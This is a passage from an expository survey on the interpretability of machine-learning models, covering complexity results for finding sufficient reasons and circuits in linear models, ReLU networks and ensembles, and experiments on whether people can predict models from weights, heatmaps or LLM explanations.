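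This always gives a smallest reason, because the guaranteed amounts add up and no set of two features can guarantee more than the top two. It works for any linear model (a feature with a negative weight helps when it is 0) and only requires sorting a list. A similar ranking gives the smallest change that flips the output. Here, setting $x_1$ to 0 is enough, since it lowers the total to 4.

Now take a network with two hidden neurons that outputs 1 if

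$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4-1)\ge 1$$

The first neuron is on only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and the second only if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the smallest sufficient reasons are {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_3$, $x_4$}. The pair {$x_1$, $x_3$} isn't sufficient, because the output is 0 if $x_2$ and $x_4$ are 0. All four features play the same role, so any score that treats such features equally ranks them the same and can't be used to distinguish sufficient pairs from insufficient ones. Fixing $x_1$ is useful only if we also fix $x_2$. In a larger network, many such combinations overlap, and a program may have to search through sets of features instead of ranking them one by one.

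Checking a proposed reason is also harder for a network than for a linear model. For a linear model, we set every free feature to its worst value and compute one sum. In a network, the worst value of one free feature can depend on the values of the others.

The exact formula for a region of a ReLU network doesn't solve this problem, because the input can move into other regions when the free features change. The formula takes little computation to get, and *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the region around an input using one linear program (a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) per neuron. But the paper's method for finding a region with a different output can, in the worst case, take a number of steps that doubles with every added neuron.

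### What the complexity classes mean

Theorists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An example is whether changing at most three features would flip a network's output. Given the features and their new values, a computer can check the answer by running the network once, but finding them may take a very long time.

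The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which a no has a short proof. One example is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason for a network's output. A single setting of the other features that changes the output proves that it isn't, but a yes requires ruling out every such setting. Σ₂ (Sigma-2), in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, covers questions with two nested searches. Asking whether a sufficient reason of at most five features exists is one of these, because we have to find a set that works against every setting of the other features. Asking whether White has a chess move that works against every reply has the same structure. #P contains counting problems, such as how many settings of the other features keep the output the same.

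A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Theorists widely believe that complete problems for NP and coNP have no polynomial-time algorithm, that those for Σ₂ are harder, and that those for #P are the hardest of the four. The results below depend on assumptions like these.

Barceló and colleagues build logical operations out of neurons, which shows why checking a reason is coNP-complete for networks. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU($x_1+x_2-1$) computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". With these two parts we can build a network for any logical formula, and the network will not be much larger than the formula. Suppose it outputs 0 on some input. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula can be true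 is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for checking reasons would also solve that problem quickly.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding small sufficient reasons is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Depth still matters on a finer scale of difficulty. Under a further assumption and a limit on the size of the weights, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

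### One input compared with all inputs

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares questions about one input with the same questions about all inputs. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input, so the remaining features never affect the prediction.

| Question | Perceptron, one input | ReLU network, one input | Perceptron, all inputs | ReLU network, all inputs |
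|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | polynomial | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary, meaning part of every sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What share of settings keep the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

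In the first two rows, the single-input questions are easy for the perceptron and hard for the network. This is the clearest proof that one prediction of a deep network can be harder to explain than one of logistic regression. The global questions in these rows are coNP-complete for both models, so hidden layers don't change their complexity class.

A global question can be hard to answer even about a perceptron. One such question is whether $x_4$ ever matters in the example with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1. It adds at most 1, so with a threshold of 6 it matters only if the other features can add up to exactly 5. They can, as 5 alone or as 3 + 2. If the threshold were 5, the others would have to add up to exactly 4, which is impossible, so $x_4$ would never matter. Deciding whether some of the other weights add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

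But subset-sum is only hard when the numbers have many digits. If the weights are rounded to two decimals, as they are in Molnar's cancer model, even a few dozen features can produce only some thousands of different totals, and a computer can list them all. Rounding doesn't help with networks, because the hard networks built from "not" and "and" use only weights of 1 and −1. So although these global questions are in the same complexity class for both models, they will usually be much easier to answer in practice for an ordinary logistic regression.

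### Why a global reason can be easier to find

For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is in a lower complexity class when the reason must hold for all inputs (a global reason) than when it must hold for only one. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the smallest global sufficient reason being unique. The features shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason, so there can be only one smallest set.

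Suppose two sets of features are each sufficient to determine the model's output, and two inputs agree on the features common to both sets. We can construct a third input that agrees with the first input on the first set and with the second input on the second set. The third input has the same output as the first because the first set is sufficient, and the same output as the second because the second set is sufficient. The first two inputs therefore have the same output, so the common features are sufficient on their own. It follows that a model has exactly one minimal global reason, a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A program can find it by trying to drop each feature once, in any order.

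None of this holds for a single input. At (1, 1, 0, 1), both {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_1$, $x_4$} are sufficient, but their common feature $x_1$ is not sufficient on its own. The number of minimal reasons can also grow exponentially. If 20 people all vote yes on a motion that needs 10 votes, any 10 of them are a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. The vote is a linear model, so ranking the features finds one immediately. A network has no such ranking, and its minimal reasons can differ in size, so the order in which a program drops features affects the size of the reason it finds.

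The unique global reason is often not very informative, because it leaves out a feature only if that feature never changes the output for any input. In the perceptron with a threshold of 6, every feature can change the output for some input, so the global reason consists of all four. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that global reasons may contain practically every feature of a model. A patient can't learn from such a reason which features determined her own score.

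For decision trees also, finding the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction is NP-complete, while the global version can be solved in polynomial time. Some sufficient reason is still easy to find, because the answers along an input's path through the tree always form one, but it may not be the smallest.

The last two rows of the table are exceptions to the pattern. A feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing it alone flips the output, so one extra run of either model is enough to check. In the perceptron, changing $x_1$ lowers the total from 9 to 4, so $x_1$ is necessary, and it appears in both smallest reasons. Checking whether a feature is necessary for *every* input is still easy for perceptrons but coNP-complete for networks, so hidden layers make only the global version of this question harder.

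Exact counting is #P-complete in all four cases, but the models differ again in how hard it is to approximate the count. Barceló and colleagues proved that for a perceptron, a computer can efficiently estimate the number of settings that produce a given output to within a small percentage. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for networks. The difference matters mainly when those settings are a tiny share of the total. Otherwise, running either model on random settings gives a good estimate, and about 26,500 runs are enough to find the share to within one percentage point with 99 percent confidence. But if only one setting in a billion changes the output, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it.

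### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason can be very long because it must also cover cases that almost never occur. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the other 999 have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. If all features are 1, a strict reason needs the first feature and 250 others. But if we fix only the first and set each of the others to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, about 500 of them will be 1, twice as many as needed. The output then stays the same with a probability above 99.9999 percent, so the first feature alone is a better explanation.

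Finding the smallest set of features that reaches an exact probability is hard even for linear models, because it involves counting. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the probability vary slightly. They argue that a rejected loan applicant who asks for a reason that holds for 95 percent of similar applicants won't mind if it holds for 94.9997 percent. An efficient algorithm for linear models can then rank the features, add them one at a time, and estimate the probability by sampling. No polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for decision trees unless a famous logic problem is much easier than theorists think, and this hardness result also applies to neural networks.

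However, the result for linear models assumes that each free feature is set by an independent coin toss. Real applicants' incomes and debts are related, so a set that holds in 95 percent of cases under that assumption may hold for a quite different share of applicants.

With probabilities, adding a feature to a reason can also make it worse. In the perceptron with four features, holding $x_1$ at 1 keeps the output the same in 7 of the 8 settings of the other features. If we also hold $x_3$ at its value of 0, the output stays the same in only 3 of 4 settings. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, because dropping two features together might work when dropping either one alone does not.

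Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that this doesn't happen when the probability is an average over all inputs. On average, knowing more features can only make the output easier to predict. They conclude that if we measure the probabilities on a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The corresponding problem for one prediction of a network is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reason within any fixed factor of the smallest size. The efficient global algorithm doesn't depend on there being only one minimal reason, since there can be exponentially many once the guarantee is below 100 percent.

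The positive result is weaker when features have many possible values. The probability for a patient is calculated from the patients in the dataset who match her on the chosen features. If everyone in the data has a different BMI, she matches only herself, so the probability is 1 whatever the model predicts. BMI would then count as a perfect global reason for any model, even one that ignores BMI. Grouping the values into ranges avoids this, but the explanation then depends on the ranges.

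Another way to explain a prediction is with a short linear formula instead of a set of features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) proved that finding the best such formula for a network is also extremely hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP^PP, a class that combines searching with counting). They then turned to a much easier problem, finding the formula that best matches the network's outputs on random cases near the input. The error they care about is how much the network's output varies among cases the formula treats alike. They showed that this error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the mismatch between the formula's and the network's outputs, where $k$ is the number of features in the formula and $\sigma$ controls how close the random cases are to the input.

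With five features and $\sigma=3$, the factor is about 1.3, so a good match ensures a good explanation. But each feature of a random case then has less than a 5 percent chance of differing from the original. With $\sigma=0$, where the cases can be anywhere, the factor is 32. The guarantee is therefore most useful close to the original input, as with the local formulas of ReLU networks.

### Two linear models together

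*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. They found that checking a sufficient reason for one prediction becomes coNP-complete with just two linear models, and finding a smallest reason is Σ₂-complete with five.

Subset-sum shows why two linear models are enough to make the problem hard. Suppose one model votes yes if a weighted sum is at least 100 and another votes yes if the same sum is at most 100. Both vote yes only when the sum is exactly 100, so finding out whether the ensemble can ever output yes requires solving a subset-sum problem. A network with two hidden neurons, like the thermometer network, can make the same check by computing the distance between a weighted sum and 100. Linear models lose their readability when combined in this way, even though each one is still easy to explain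 by itself. As before, the problem is hard with so few models only if the numbers have many digits.

Combinations of decision trees are easier to explain. For a fixed number of trees, a program can check reasons in polynomial time by going through every combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can easily go through, but 100 such trees have $10^{200}$. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter.

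### The cost of finding a circuit

So far the explanations have consisted of input features. Researchers who study the inside of networks look for circuits instead. Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero. They find that the relation between one input and all inputs is reversed:

| Is there a small set of ... | For one input | For all inputs |
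|---|---|---|
| input features that guarantees the output? | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| neurons that reproduces the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

To check a circuit on one input, we only have to run it once, so the only search is for the circuit itself. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, we also have to search through the inputs. With input features, we need this second search even when explaining a single prediction, because a set of features is a sufficient reason only if the prediction stays the same under every change to the other features.

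Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the smallest circuit is hard to approximate, even in shallow networks. The same is true of several related problems, such as finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output. To rule out Mueller's problem of parts that can replace each other, we would need to know whether an output stays the same no matter which few neurons we remove from a given group. Deciding this is coNP-complete, but if the group is small, we can test every combination (32,768 for 15 neurons).

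Some questions about a network's parts are easy to answer. A program can find neurons that respond strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to other pictures by running the network on both sets and comparing the activations. It can also easily find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron it needs in order to work. The program switches off neurons one after another until the output changes, and the circuit just before that change is quasi-minimal. This circuit may still contain any number of superfluous neurons.

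Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods succeed at this easier task. For example, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes a component whenever doing so has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general. This would explain why such methods often return circuits with unnecessary parts. Adolfi and colleagues also think some circuits match a network on test data but fail elsewhere partly because finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder than finding one that works for a single input. They may be right, but we would expect such failures from any method that tests only some inputs, even if the underlying problem were easy.

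Newer work pursues two narrower guarantees, neither of which covers all inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change somewhat. It also describes a method by Hadad and colleagues (2026) for certifying that a given circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input.

### What the proofs say about trained networks and human readers

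All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every network, and the proofs use networks built from logical formulas or subset-sum problems. The theorems don't rule out that training produces networks that are much easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but believe the experimental evidence is against it, because current methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results or fail. I don't find this very convincing, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

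Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 doesn't matter much. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the results on smallest sufficient reasons to continuous inputs. It also shows that when reasons must withstand every change within a certain distance, it is computationally hard even to guarantee finding one within roughly a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size, where $n$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that factor is about 100.

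These limits don't directly determine how long a heuristic method takes in practice, since such a method doesn't guarantee the size of its answer. Looking for a minimal reason, one from which no feature can be removed, instead of the *smallest* reason can also save a lot of work. Finding a minimal reason for one prediction takes only one check per feature. Each check is coNP-complete for a network, but some programs are designed for such verification problems, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* suggests using them for the global version.

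A strict guarantee may also be the wrong goal, because it covers every combination of feature values, including patients who could not exist and images that are half photograph and half random pixels. The network never learned to handle such inputs, and its odd outputs on them can make a reason longer than it needs to be for real cases.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur try to avoid both problems by training networks to explain their own predictions through a second output, which marks the features each prediction depends on. During training, the network also processes a copy of the input in which the unmarked features have other values. Training penalizes the network if the prediction changes, and also for each feature it marks. On image and language tasks, the marked sets were small and faithful, and they took much less time to produce than those of competing methods, with comparable accuracy. But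 the method requires training a new network, so it doesn't explain one already in use, and it doesn't prove that the marked features are sufficient.

Complexity theory measures the work of computing an explanation, which can be very different from the work of reading it. Suppose a perceptron has a million features with equal weights and outputs 1 if at least half of the features are 1. For an input of all ones, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 500,000 features. Lipton's diabetes model with a million inputs illustrates the same problem. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven items in mind, and only four or five if the items interact.

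A decision set is a collection of short if-then rules that anyone can read, but Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. Barceló and colleagues say they don't consider their measure the right definition of interpretability. They present it as a way to test a common belief, and the result depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally easier for linear models than for decision trees, but counting is harder.

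## Experiments on whether people can follow a model

Researchers test whether people can follow a model by giving them the model, or an explanation of it, and asking them to predict its output. The theorems don't settle this question because they are about the number of steps a computer takes.

### Three small models on paper

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested the common belief that decision trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than neural networks. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and paid them $3.50 each. Every participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

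The models classified artificial data with two, three or five inputs. The inputs had letters instead of names, so participants couldn't guess an answer from general knowledge. Participants read the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for each step and used Google's search bar to convert the total to a probability. A probability above 0.5 meant yes. For the network, they filled in a similar worksheet for every neuron, with one page per layer.

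Participants then answered a "what if" question, in which one input changed slightly and they had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the change flipped the output half of the time, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on either task.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
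|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the output | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The experiment showed that logistic regression is easier than the network to reason about after a change. Participants did not do significantly better than chance on the "what if" question about the network. The experiment did not show that logistic regression is also easier to compute.

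Both negative findings depend on a strict correction. Slack and colleagues considered 28 statistical tests, so they multiplied every p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) by 28. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.046 for the difference in computing outputs and about 0.028 for the network's "what if" score, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. Logistic regression may therefore have a small advantage in computing outputs too, and people may do slightly better than chance on "what if" questions about networks.

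It makes sense that the difference was larger on the second task. Computing a network's output takes the same kind of arithmetic as logistic regression, only more of it. In one of the logistic regressions, input *a* had a weight of 0.2, so raising *a* by 10 always added 2 to the total already on the page. In a network, the same change goes through several neurons, some of which may switch on or off.

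One of the networks shows the difficulty participants faced. With inputs of −85 and −17, all three neurons in the last hidden layer are off, so the output depends only on the final constant, −4.78, and the answer is no. Changing the first input to −89 pushes two of the three neurons' sums further below zero and leaves the third unchanged, so all three stay off and the answer is still no. Someone who knows about activation patterns can see this without redoing the calculation, but a person who has just seen their first neural network on a worksheet probably can't.

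Of the people who computed the network's output correctly, 61 percent also got the "what if" question right, compared with 72 percent for logistic regression and 83 percent for the tree. This is a problem for Lipton's idea of simulatability as a test of understanding, because a person can carry out every step of a model and still not know how the output depends on the inputs.

The scores for logistic regression are also low for a model widely considered transparent. If some participants knew the answer and the rest tossed a coin, a score of 64 percent means only about 27 percent knew it. The same estimate gives 54 percent for the tree and 20 percent for the network. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the worksheets.

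The network's exact size is unclear. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three neurons, but the worksheet it reproduces shows two hidden layers of three neurons each. With two inputs, the network would have 13 numbers according to the text and 25 according to the worksheet. The worksheet is probably more reliable, since participants used it. Either way, the network was hundreds of times smaller than the one with 10,801 numbers in the first section.

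### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also measured difficulty in a way that applies to every type of model, by rewriting the prediction code in plain Python and counting the arithmetic and logical operations in each run. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: reading the input, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. An input that went through five questions needed 17 operations in total, and one that went through ten needed 32. For logistic regression and the networks, the count did not depend on the input.

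They had predicted, before collecting the data, that a higher operation count would mean more time and more mistakes. The data supported the prediction about time well, and some people spent over 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend within the other two types of model.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But the researchers tested no trees or logistic regressions of that size, so the cause could be the structure of the networks rather than the number of steps. If the limit is real, it is far below the more than 20,000 operations that the network with 10,801 numbers needs for one prediction.

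The "what if" results show a weakness in using the operation count to measure understanding. The count covers only the work of computing an output from scratch. When one input changes, a person can update a logistic regression with a single multiplication and addition, however many inputs it has, but in a network the change can affect every later neuron. Two models with the same count can therefore differ greatly in how easy it is to answer questions about them.

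Slack and colleagues regard their two tasks as a minimum requirement for interpretability. They give the example of a defence lawyer who may want to check how a model calculated a client's risk score, and to argue about how the score would change if one fact about the client were slightly different. A model that people can't use in this way is not interpretable even for a single input. Success at the tasks only shows that people can follow a toy model in this particular layout. A better layout might well raise participants' scores, particularly for the network.

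### Professionals and the weights of logistic regression

Crowd workers may do badly because such models are new to them. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested people with more experience. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. Of these, 46 responded, and 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions for the analysis.

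Participants saw six scenarios, each with two models. For each model, they saw the intercept, two weights, an input and the resulting output. One feature then changed, and they had to say whether the output would go up or down and by roughly how much. The options for the size were 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know".

One model was a logistic regression and the other was a simplified version of it. The simplified version replaces the S-shaped curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line, which stops at 0 and 1:

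$$p \approx 0.5+\frac{\text{log-odds}}{5.2}$$

With this formula, one more unit of log-odds always adds about 0.19 to the probability, unless the result reaches 0 or 1.

Participants predicted the direction of the change only slightly better with the straight-line model. The sign of a weight is enough to answer that question in either model. But they estimated the size of the change correctly much more often with the straight-line model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 23 to 50 percentage points. For the logistic regression, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few answers were right. At the end, 13 people said the straight-line model was easier to use, one preferred the logistic regression, and most chose neither.

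An example in the paper shows why the size is hard to estimate. Alice has a risk of 10 percent and Bob has a risk of 25 percent. A feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit for both, which multiplies their odds by 5. Alice has to convert 0.1 into odds of 0.111, multiply by 5 to get 0.556, and convert this back into a probability of 36 percent. The same steps give Bob 62.5 percent. If the lender counts a risk of 50 percent or more as high, only Bob becomes high-risk, and neither could have seen this from the weight alone.

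However, Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of models they were looking at. Participants who didn't know that a model was a logistic regression couldn't pick the right formula and could only look for a pattern in the three training examples. The experiment is good evidence that publishing the weights is not enough, but weaker evidence that professionals can't use a logistic regression when they know it is one. On the log-odds scale, answering the question would have taken one multiplication. The simpler model also has a drawback, since it rounds risks below about 7 percent down to 0 and those above about 93 percent up to 1.

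### When visible weights make people worse

In linear regression, the weighted sum is already the prediction, with no S-shaped curve applied to it, so the weights should be easier to use. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with four experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments.

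The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same apart from one unusual case, so any difference in behaviour on the ordinary apartments came from the display. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

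People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in their first two experiments. This result fits Molnar's doubt that anyone can picture a linear model with five inputs.

Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at correcting a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, even though they had all the information needed to spot the problem. They probably had too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

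### Predicting a model from an explanation

Nobody can work through a large network on a worksheet, so experiments with larger models give people an explanation instead. A common kind is a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most for the output. Researchers usually can't be certain that a heatmap for a real network is right, so *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented classifier with a known rule.

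The inputs were wiggly curves, each with a peak or valley added at a random place. The supposed AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The curves were so irregular that people could hardly find the right place without help. A heatmap marked this place but did not show whether to look for a peak, a valley or something else. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

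Participants got 69 percent right with fully correct heatmaps, where guessing would give 50 percent. They scored 62.5 percent when the highlighted area covered only 85 percent of the right place, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this drop was real. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, they scored 54.4 and 52.5 percent, close to guessing. Faithful explanations are clearly better than inaccurate ones, but below some level of accuracy it makes little difference how wrong they are.

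The rule fits in one sentence, yet only 23 of the 51 participants who had a perfect explanation of it got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Twelve of these 23 could name the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI looked for. The other 11 named something else or no pattern, though some may have found the rule hard to put into words. A heatmap shows which parts of the input the model used, but the reader still has to work out how the model used them.

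People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the least accurate heatmaps, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though the group as a whole did barely better than chance.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its own answers in plain words, which seems more helpful than a heatmap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw one question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

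The explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help, but such a small gain in accuracy in a group of 28 is weak evidence for this.

Participants' comments show when an explanation was useful. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer when asked whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the second question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Some questions replaced an assumption behind the first one, for example by asking whether France's leader would visit Berlin if he were a president instead of a king. On these, accuracy was 36 percent without the explanation and 40 percent with it, both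 below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

Newer models write out a long series of steps before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether people can read it that way. The researchers took solutions to school maths problems by two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

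Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to pick the one of four earlier sentences whose removal would change a given later sentence. On average they got 29 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. A background in science or experience with AI made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

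But one of the questions suggests that this test measures something narrower than understanding. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option was an earlier sentence that gave this length, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence with the length made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives the number. As with the smoke alarm that has two detectors, removing one source has no effect when the other is enough. A reader who picks the sentence with the length is wrong about the effect of deleting it, but has a reasonable idea of where the number came from. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but it is less clear that people misunderstand the argument in the text.

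### Predicting the model by solving the task

People who know the subject can often predict a model's output without understanding the model. If they work out the right answer and the model is usually right, they will usually match it. Slack and colleagues avoided this problem by using nameless inputs, and Baer and colleagues by using meaningless curves, but the participants in Hong and Roth's experiment could answer the question themselves. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a paper on explaining a model that recognises birds, partly separates the ability to answer correctly from the ability to predict the model. It reports how often participants named the right bird and how often they named the bird that the model chose.

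The same problem affects the popular practice of saving money by using language models in place of human participants. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label short texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test set, so always giving the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets the language models scored over 70 percent with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations improved their scores only slightly.

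Replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1" prevents this but creates another loophole. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which label each code stood for. It beat all the real explanations of its kind, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

Language models can also be a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people. Hong and Roth also ran their test on two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time.

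### Beginners with research tools

All of these participants had a fixed display and little time, whereas researchers who study a large network can run it thousands of times, look at its activations and change them. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to thirteen philosophy graduate students who were beginners. The students used a method that translates a language model's intermediate activations into the words they are closest to, and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

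Ten of the students finished the exercise, and nine found something that looked interesting. One student wanted to know whether the model associates jobs with gender, and gave it the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high in several intermediate layers, but the model's final output was "co", probably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this one case. Others could think of questions and write single prompts, but had trouble designing experiments that covered many cases.

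Lincroft and colleagues then built a tool that needs no programming and lets users copy an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. They compared it with an existing teaching tool in an experiment with 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, as did one of the 29 who used the existing tool. A knowledge test afterwards showed no clear difference between the groups, but the experiment was too small to establish that they had learned equally much.

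Lincroft and colleagues tested beginners, so their results do not show how much experts can learn with the same methods. To measure that, trained researchers would have to study a large network for weeks and then predict what it does on new inputs. Scores from worksheets and heatmaps can't replace this experiment, because an expert with a computer doesn't have to do the arithmetic by hand and can test guesses immediately.

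## Tests of methods that explain one prediction of a deep network

Baer and colleagues knew which of their heatmaps were correct because they had invented the classifier. Heatmaps for a real deep network usually come from an attribution method, a program that scores each input feature for one prediction. Nobody knows the correct scores in advance, so researchers have to test these methods indirectly.

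### How the methods calculate their scores

The simplest method is a saliency map, which shows the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel, and marks large rates as bright spots. Gradients of images look noisy, so a variant, SmoothGrad, averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Both methods can miss features that clearly matter. For example, if an alarm needs only one of its two smoke detectors to sense smoke and both do, the gradient for each detector is zero.

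Integrated gradients avoids this problem by moving gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and averaging the gradient along the way. With input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Programs approximate the integral with a few dozen steps. For the smoke alarm, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for each detector is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each detector scores 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

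*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar pixels, then makes copies with some patches hidden. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the small linear model can be very different from the network.

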